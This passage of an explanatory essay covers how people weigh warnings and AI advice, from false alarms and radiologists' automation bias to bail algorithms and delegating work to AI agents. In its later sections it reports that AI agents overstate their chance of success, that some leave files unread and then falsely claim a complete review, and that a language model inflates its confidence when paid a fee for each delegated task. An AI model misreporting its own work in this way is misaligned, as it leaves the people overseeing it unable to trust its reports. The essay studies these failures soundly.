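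Even if false alarms do lead to deaths, reducing them can mean missing more tornadoes, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) describes. Fewer false alarms can save lives overall only if people respond to the remaining warnings often enough to make up for the misses.

According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), hazard warnings with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance, though the agencies that issue them can reduce scepticism and build trust by being open. If a system's warnings are right 25% of the time, a single false alarm is very weak evidence against it, and ten in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Repeated false alarms seem to have changed behaviour in Carnation, a town in Washington state with a siren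 that warns of dam failure. After several false alarms, its mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming, according to Nautilus' *Crying wolf in an age of alarms*. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

### Adding a probability to the warning

Stating a probability can protect trust because it prepares people for false alarms. A warning that simply predicts ice is wrong if the roads stay clear, but one that gives a 30% chance of ice already implies that they probably will.

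*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to follow advice, using a simulated road-salting task. On each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a moderate cry-wolf effect among the 354 participants, who were less willing to follow the advice when there were more false alarms. Adding the probability of freezing made them follow the advice more often and improved their decisions. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), people used snow forecasts to decide whether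 to close schools. Inaccurate forecasts lowered trust, but less so when they included probabilities.

A simpler alternative is a graded warning, which has two or more levels of alarm. Suppose the hospital system gives a red alarm above the high alert level and an amber one between the middle and high levels. Of the 650 warnings, 211 are then red and 439 are amber, and 54% of the red ones and 11% of the amber ones are right. If responding costs 100 and prevents a loss of 500, it is worthwhile when the chance of an event is above 20%. Staff who cannot tell the warnings apart should therefore respond to all of them, because 25% are right, and the responses cost 65,000. With graded alarms, staff can respond only to the red ones, which costs 21,100 for the responses and 23,500 for the 47 events that follow amber alarms, or 44,600 in total.

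Information about an alarm's reliability may help people less if they can learn its record themselves. Participants in Schuler's experiments learned after each trial whether the alarm had been right. Those who were also given information about its reliability adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who were not.

### When ignoring a warning is a sound decision

A user with no other evidence should ignore a warning when its PPV is below the action threshold. At the low alert level, only 9% of the hospital system's warnings are right, so someone whose threshold is 20% should not respond.

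The threshold depends on what responding involves. Suppose a nurse can quickly check the patient, at a cost of 10, and learn for certain whether the patient needs the treatment that costs 100 and prevents a loss of 500. The check saves 400 whenever the warning is true, so it is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2.5% chance of being true. A 9% chance then justifies a check but not immediate treatment. If the nurse is busy, checking makes other patients wait, which raises the threshold, and she may be right to skip it.

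An alert's usefulness also depends on what the user already knows. A correct sepsis alert is of little use to a doctor who has already diagnosed the sepsis and given antibiotics. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years has good reason to dismiss a general warning about combining them. The relevant PPV is for that type of alert in similar patients, so a record of trivial duplicate-drug alerts is no reason to dismiss an allergy alert from the same software.

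When the possible loss is very large, people can have good reason to respond even to an alarm that has usually been false. If evacuating Carnation takes an hour and someone who stayed through a real dam failure would lose forty years of life, evacuating is worthwhile when the chance of a real failure is above about 1 in 350,000. Several false alarms cannot show that the chance is lower than that. Residents who wait for confirmation are making a mistake unless they can get it quickly enough to escape.

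## What experienced professionals get wrong

Unlike the residents of Carnation, who could not inspect the dam when the siren sounded, a radiologist who gets a warning from an AI can look at the X-ray herself. She has also read thousands of others, which should help her notice when the AI is wrong. Experience does help with this, though less than one might hope. It seems to help much less with deciding how much to change one's mind in response to an AI's probability, or whether one knows something that justifies overriding it.

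### Following wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it alongside later work on how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers gave them made-up suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

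The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still misread most of the images that came with one. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, cites the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced radiologists show automation bias.

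Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop from 80% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the most experienced group would have scored 65% alone, for example, right suggestions added about 15 points and wrong ones took away about 20. A wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer. The researchers also decided how often the supposed AI made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a real system would do.

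An AI that is usually right can help on balance even if its mistakes mislead people. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each image, which is the standard method. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI.

Two later studies also compared how people with different amounts of experience respond to wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues gave 21 clinicians case notes about children and asked whether each child had autism. For half the cases, software highlighted relevant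 behaviour in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

| Task and measure | Least experienced | Middle | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: correct ratings with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | about 80% → 20% | about 80% → 25% | about 80% → 46% |
| Brain scans with a false alarm: rated unremarkable without AI, then with it | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Autism: correct diagnoses with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 69% → 0% | – | 56% → 67% |

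In all three studies, the most experienced people resisted wrong advice best. The two later studies suggest that experience can protect people almost completely, but both are very small. Each percentage in the brain scan study comes from 30 readings, and only about ten decisions in the autism study involved wrong advice, judging by its percentages. The autism study is also a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

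In the autism study, the clinicians who had completed their training also went against the software in 7 of the 16 decisions where it was right. They may have paid little attention to its suggestions, which would protect them from its mistakes but also keep them from benefiting when it was right. Overall, clinicians diagnosed 57% of cases correctly with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

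Doctors also rejected correct advice in a larger simulation, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The physicians gave an opinion, saw the AI's markings and then decided whether to order a CT scan, which would settle the question. On X-rays where the collapsed lung was hard to see, physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI marked the collapsed lung, they ordered a scan 211 of those times but not the other 128.

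The AI's markings led physicians at every level of seniority to ask for significantly more scans, so senior physicians were willing to accept help. However, the AI in this simulation was always right, so the study didn't test whether senior physicians would have rejected bad advice more often. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because intended scans rose by 5.7 percentage points even for patients without a pneumothorax, whose X-rays the AI left unmarked. Some of the increase may come from the wording of the questions, because at first physicians could ask for a scan only by saying they were unsure.

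A doctor who changes an assessment after seeing an AI's advice may have looked at the image again or simply deferred to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms. When they changed a rating, they cited a finding they had overlooked about as often as they cited greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Agreement from an AI can therefore make a doctor more confident in a rating without giving her a better reason for that confidence.

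### Giving an AI's probability the wrong weight

A radiologist can sometimes see that an AI has marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, but it is harder to tell from an image that a 40% chance of disease should have been 20%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists use such probabilities when reading chest X-rays.

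The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that a patient had each of several abnormalities, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. Sixty-eight radiologists judged the same patients with and without AI, so the researchers could see how the AI changed each person's estimates. Of these, 33 waited at least two weeks before judging the same patient again, so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. The other 35 always gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

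The experiment used CheXpert, a 2019 AI model that uses only the X-ray, and its first results date from 2023 or earlier. The findings may not apply to newer systems that also use a patient's history or can discuss a case.

Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five chest specialists as the right answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, which measures how well estimates separate cases with a condition from those without it, was 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's and the radiologists' estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked.

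When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were on average 18% closer to the AI's, but no more accurate overall. By contrast, seeing the patient's history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' judgement.

The AI had no average effect on radiologists' performance because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition a probability close to zero, or when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

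Someone who combined the evidence correctly should not get worse on average from seeing the AI's estimate, because she could always ignore it. To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the following model:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A person who combines the evidence correctly gives full weight to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and to her own (*d* = 1), and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of full weight and their own nearly full weight. In this version, they also showed correlation neglect by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

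Giving the AI too little weight doesn't always make up for counting the same evidence twice, because correlation neglect can also make a radiologist change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's figure is twice the base rate, so if its evidence were independent of hers, it would raise her estimate to 73%. If she gives that evidence a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate to 56%.

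However, the AI's figure may already reflect the shadow. Suppose that on X-rays with this kind of shadow, the AI gives a figure of about 40% twice as often when the condition is absent as when it is present. A figure of 40% is then evidence against the condition, and the correct estimate is 33%. The radiologist should have lowered her estimate, but she raised it. Her reluctance to trust the AI made the error smaller.

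Agarwal and colleagues identified the cases in which radiologists who neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own would adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. In these cases, seeing the AI's probability increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042, about a fifth of the overall average error of 0.22. Combining the evidence correctly would have reduced the error by 0.085.

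The AI helped 48% of the radiologists. A later analysis of the same data found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Another analysis found that people who knew their own accuracy better gained more, which was also true in Caplin and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Unfamiliarity and distrust don't easily explain why the AI didn't help more of the radiologists, since they had studied 50 examples of its output beforehand and only 16% considered it inaccurate.

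If these mistakes can't be corrected, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions. Their calculation weighs accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time, but leaves out questions such as who would be legally responsible for an AI's diagnosis. It also assumes that the five specialists were right, though the main findings held under several other definitions of the right answer.

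Doctors have also failed to benefit from a language model that outperformed them. In a trial of GPT-4, a model from 2023, doctors with access to it scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez cautions that the review found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis.

### Overriding an algorithm without better information

Hospital staff often had good reason to override prescribing alerts, because many were irrelevant. American bail judges have a much worse record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested again before the case ended. It used a simple points system based on facts such as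 age and criminal record, and recommended whether to release or detain the defendant.

The law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could disagree with the algorithm about that risk. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may agree with it about a defendant's risk but accept more risk than the algorithm's designers would. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had picked the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

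Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Counting only released defendants could bias the comparison, because judges might have detained the most dangerous people with low scores.

The court's rota helped solve this problem because it assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at about the same time and place, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores, judges who released 90% saw misconduct in 13% of those they released, and judges who released 95% saw it in 13.5%. Extending that trend to judges who release everyone in this group gives an estimated rate of 14%, which is the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same group. A judge who released 80% of all defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16% therefore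 did about 2 points worse than the algorithm.

The method depends on that line continuing in the same direction. Angelova and colleagues show how much this matters by ignoring the random assignment and assuming the best or worst about every detained defendant. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But some judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so the line does not have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

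In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Their decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen whom to release at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Overall, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The judges apparently detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

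These figures come from a working paper, but Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society. These checks matter because the judges might have had aims other than preventing missed court dates, such as preventing violence.

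The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Luck probably doesn't explain all the differences between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts risk poorly, and too little on the warning signs court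 officers had recorded.

When the weaker judges had just heard that a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct. One defendant's violent offence is almost no evidence about the next defendant, whose risk the algorithm had already estimated from many past cases.

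Neither years of experience, a law degree, nor past work as a prosecutor predicted which judges did better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one of them could easily reach statistical significance by chance. They describe their evidence on why some judges did better as suggestive, partly because any one judge's skill is hard to measure precisely.

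Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations. A recommendation for leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who followed the algorithm may get less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

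### When experience helps

Experience has helped most when a professional could check the AI's answer directly. A specialist who has seen many harmless variations in blood vessels can recognise one that an AI has marked as an aneurysm. But years of reading X-rays without AI don't teach a radiologist how much of what she sees is already reflected in the AI's probability. A bail judge has an additional problem, because she can't tell which detentions were unnecessary. She may see the harm when someone she released commits a crime, but she never learns whether someone she detained would have committed one.

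Professionals often have information that an AI lacks. A cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes an infection more likely, and having no cough makes cancer more likely. CheXpert could not use such facts, which may be why the patient's history improved the radiologists' judgements. The better bail judges also seem to have gained from knowing about defendants' mental health and finances. But extra information justifies an override only if it helps to predict the outcome, and much of what the weaker judges relied on did not. A radiologist who knows about a cough has a better reason to depart from CheXpert's estimate than one who has looked at the X-ray again and feels more certain.

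Most clinical studies cannot show whether professionals use an AI well, because they only compare people's performance with and without it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 86% reported positive results by their own measures, mostly short-term ones such as accuracy or time saved. If a doctor's score rises from 70% to 80% with an AI that scores 90% alone, that counts as a success in such a comparison, but patients would have done better with the AI's answers. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which doctors and AI together rarely outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone. The results varied with the doctors' expertise.

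Experience may also protect professionals less once they work with AI every day. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. The study compared periods before and after the change, so differences between patients or other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, using AI could make doctors worse at catching its mistakes. Newer doctors might never develop the skill to the same degree.

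## Handing work to an AI that estimates its own success

The radiologists and judges used an algorithm's estimates about patients and defendants, but someone who hands a whole job to an AI needs an estimate about the AI itself. An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. A user can ask it for the probability that it will succeed. That probability is a capability forecast about one task, and a user who delegates the task takes the risk that the forecast is wrong.

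Suppose a job takes a user 60 minutes. If she delegates it to an AI, she spends 15 minutes checking the result, plus 60 minutes doing the job herself if the AI has failed. At a success probability of *p*, delegating takes her 15 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average, so it saves time when *p* is above 15/60, or 25%. This is the cost-loss rule again, with the check as the cost and the saved hour as the loss avoided.

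If the AI gives itself a 77% chance of success, she expects to spend 28.8 minutes per job. If its true success rate is 22%, she will spend 61.8 minutes on average. That is only 1.8 minutes more than if she never delegated, but her schedule will be off by more than half an hour per job. The mistake wastes much more time if the stated 77% persuades her to skip the check. Suppose a failure she doesn't catch takes up 120 minutes of her time later. At 77%, skipping the check seems to take 27.6 minutes on average, slightly less than checking, but at 22% it takes 93.6.

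### How well agents predict their own success

The 77% and 22% come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026). The paper tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each task, one copy of a model wrote the solution and another estimated the chance of success. The estimating copy could read the code but not run it. It gave one estimate before the work began, others during the work and one after reviewing the finished solution. In a variant of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

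| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Estimate after ordinary review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | about 70% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | about 64% | 61% | about 47% |

All three models were overconfident, but in the example this would change the decision only for Gemini 3 Pro, whose true success rate is below the 25% threshold. At their true success rates, delegating to GPT-5.2-Codex would take 54 minutes on average and delegating to Claude Opus 4.5 would take 58.8, both slightly less than an hour.

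The estimates also did little to distinguish tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. The models had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64 before starting, where 0.5 is guessing, and between 0.51 and 0.58 after an ordinary review. Seeing the finished solution therefore did not help and may have hurt, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. If the user could tell in advance which 35% of tasks GPT-5.2-Codex would get right, and delegated only those, her average time would fall from 54 minutes to about 44.

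Estimates made during the work were no more useful for two of the models. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through a task to 17% when it was three quarters through, but the drop was similar for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Gemini's estimates did become somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures.

Telling the AI to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the prompts tested, but cost about twice as much ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23). In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting review found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%. The fix failed. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more on failures than on successes, though the difference was not statistically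 significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both by about the same amount. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit actual results worked far better for that model, cutting the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 points to 1. But rescaling cannot improve the ranking of tasks. Because the model's estimates barely separated successes from failures, most of the corrected estimates would be near 35%, much like those of Model A, which was calibrated but nearly useless.

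Asking several models may not give a user a more reliable prediction. On 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before starting about whether the solution would probably work, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Treating their agreement as three independent opinions would be correlation neglect.

### Results on newer models

Later models also overestimate their success, some much more than others. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting tasks on a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest openly available models, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two models small enough to run on a personal device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts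 and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A user who has learned how often one AI succeeds when it predicts 88% therefore can't assume that another AI will succeed as often.

Some newer models may underrate their work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and then scored the results from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high. These scores are grades for finished work, not probabilities of success, so they can't be put straight into the delegation formula.

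The agents also usually overestimated how long they would take. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes and took 17.5. A user who relied on the agents' forecasts of both success and time would expect too much of the result and wait too long to look at it.

Agents' overconfidence matters more because they often fail at long jobs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, coding tasks in which each step builds on the last. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model, and all but the best model completed at most 17.8% of their attempts. At that rate, the user in the example does better to work alone. But an attempt counts only if every step earns full credit, and a partly correct result might still save her some of the hour. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence early in a long task was a weak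 predictor of whether they would fail. Halfway through, they reported 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time.

A user could look at how agents have done on similar tasks instead of asking the agent for an estimate. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, predict an agent's chance of success on a new coding task from features such as the problem statement and the state of the existing code. Even a simple record of past successes would have shown that Gemini 3 Pro's 99% estimate was too high.

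### What the check has to catch

The example assumes that 15 minutes is enough to find out whether the AI has failed, but a finished-looking result is weak evidence that it succeeded. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, submitted a solution on every run and solved the problem on 44% of them. A Gemini model submitted on only 70% of runs but solved the problem on 50%, so about 71% of its submissions were right. Because the Gemini model sometimes submitted nothing, its submissions were better evidence of success than GPT-5's.

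The agent's own report is also a poor substitute for a check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review a set of files left some unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. Someone who only reads the report may finish in five minutes and wrongly conclude that the job is done. If a reliable check takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the AI needs a 50% chance of success for delegation to save time.

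### Carrying one task's result over to the next

People often decide whether to delegate without any stated probability, relying on what they remember of the AI's earlier work, which may have been on a different kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how far experience with an AI on one task carries over to another. They gave 240 Americans three ten-question tasks in random order. The supposed AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-plan questions and 90% of the picture questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also repeatedly estimated the AI's chance of getting the next question right.

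Participants who ended one task with 10 points more belief in the AI started the next with about 3 to 4 points more. Suppose one user finishes the picture task thinking the AI is right 90% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task thinking it is right 30% of the time. At that rate, they would start the travel task roughly 18 to 26 points apart, although neither has seen the AI plan a trip. If the second user starts at 20% and both delegate only when their belief is at least 25%, only the first delegates.

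Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. The participants believed they were using one system, and someone who knows nothing about its travel planning can reasonably take its other answers as weak evidence of its general quality. The experiment shows that people generalise between tasks, but not whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much for the AI systems they normally use.

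Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Participants first said what they would believe after one more right answer and after one more wrong one. Their responses show how many observations their current opinion is worth, which determines the correct change. Someone whose 70% is worth ten observations should drop to 7/11, or about 64%, after seeing one mistake, but a typical participant would drop only to about 67%. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions may explain part of this shortfall, because they would make people look less responsive than they are.

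A 10-point increase in people's belief in the AI's accuracy raised their odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%, each with the other held constant. People who trusted automation more also started with higher expectations of the AI, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale.

Correcting an AI can also raise people's expectations of it. In an experiment reported in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people gave feedback to an agent moving around a grid and then judged its updated version. They tended to assume that their feedback had improved it, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make it worse.

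### When a small error changes the whole decision

In the experiment with three tasks, people gradually delegated more as their belief in the AI rose. A person who followed the delegation rule exactly would switch all at once when the belief crossed the threshold. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who switch this way. Each worker chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check the AI's output, weighing the chance of success against the effort.

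In their main example, success is worth 8 to the worker and failure is worth −6, a difference of 14. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the expected value of the outcome by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4, so it is worthwhile only if it saves the worker more than 1.4 in effort. A worker who would save only 1 should do every such job by hand. But if the same worker overestimates the AI's success rate by 5 points, at 70%, the expected loss appears to be only 0.7, and delegating every such job looks better.

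Near the threshold, a worker who makes the wrong choice loses little, because the two options are almost equally good. In the example, each job delegated by mistake loses the worker 0.4 and the employer 2.3. The employer loses more because a success instead of a failure is worth 26 to it, and it bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If workers think the AI succeeds only 60% of the time, some who should delegate do the job by hand instead.

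Huang and colleagues treat errors in belief as one extension of the model and focus mainly on small differences in how well workers detect AI mistakes, which can produce the same sudden switches. A better AI can lower the quality of some people's work, because workers who are bad at checking may start to delegate without checking. The switches are sharp partly because the model includes no penalty for changing how one works. When the researchers added a small penalty that grew with the amount delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work.

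### An agent that gains by sounding sure

An agent's estimate could also be wrong because someone profits when users believe it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether its chance of success on each task is high or low and reports one or the other. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and sees its performance only when she delegates.

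They prove that complete honesty can't last in their two-round version of the game. If the user believed that every report of high confidence was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck. The agent could then exaggerate without hurting its reputation, so it would. How often it exaggerates depends on how much it values the fee now compared with the fee it might lose later. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it exaggerates on every difficult task. The agent may also understate its chances so that the user does the job herself and never sees it fail. This can happen only when she thinks most agents are dishonest.

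The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task were equally common, more than a third of its confident reports would be about tasks it would probably fail.

In another test, the model estimated its own accuracy on mathematics questions. Its average confidence was 9.6 percentage points above its accuracy when it was asked directly, and 19.2 points above when it had a fee to gain. Answers it rated at least 90% likely to be right were right 87% of the time when it was asked directly and 74% of the time with a fee at stake. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted reports like those in the first test would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest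 agent. Most of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, because she still could not tell which confident reports were true.

The users in these tests were simulated, and the researchers wrote the model's motive into its instructions. The results show that a model can respond to such a motive, but they don't show that commercial agents exaggerate for profit. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied were overconfident even with no fee at stake.

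### How approval habits change with use

Coding agents normally ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, but users can switch on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, do this. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

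Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve or refuse each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. On this reading, experienced users have replaced many small checks with fewer, better-placed ones. This could save time without letting more mistakes through, but the data don't include how many mistakes users missed, so we can't tell whether it does. People who had bad experiences may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would make long-standing users look more trusting even if nobody changed their habits.

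### Developers' misjudged speed

The delegation rule depends on how long tasks take the user as well as the AI's chance of success, and even experienced people can also misjudge those times. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

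In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterward they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Doing the work barely corrected their estimate, perhaps because someone who does a task with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without it.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since it came from a small group using the tools of early 2025. METR's update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), reports a later trial in which tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before, and about 4% less for new recruits. Both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without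 AI. It thinks AI probably does speed developers up now. A developer who is sure of this could still be wrong about how much, and the 2025 trial suggests that feeling faster is weak evidence of having saved time.

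## How people and companies act on forecasts of AI capability

A developer who misjudges how much time AI saves her could time herself with and without it, but nobody can check a forecast about future AI systems that way. Many of these forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. AGI has no base rate, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting it, which makes it hard to tell whether they are calibrated.

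### What the experts' dates refer to

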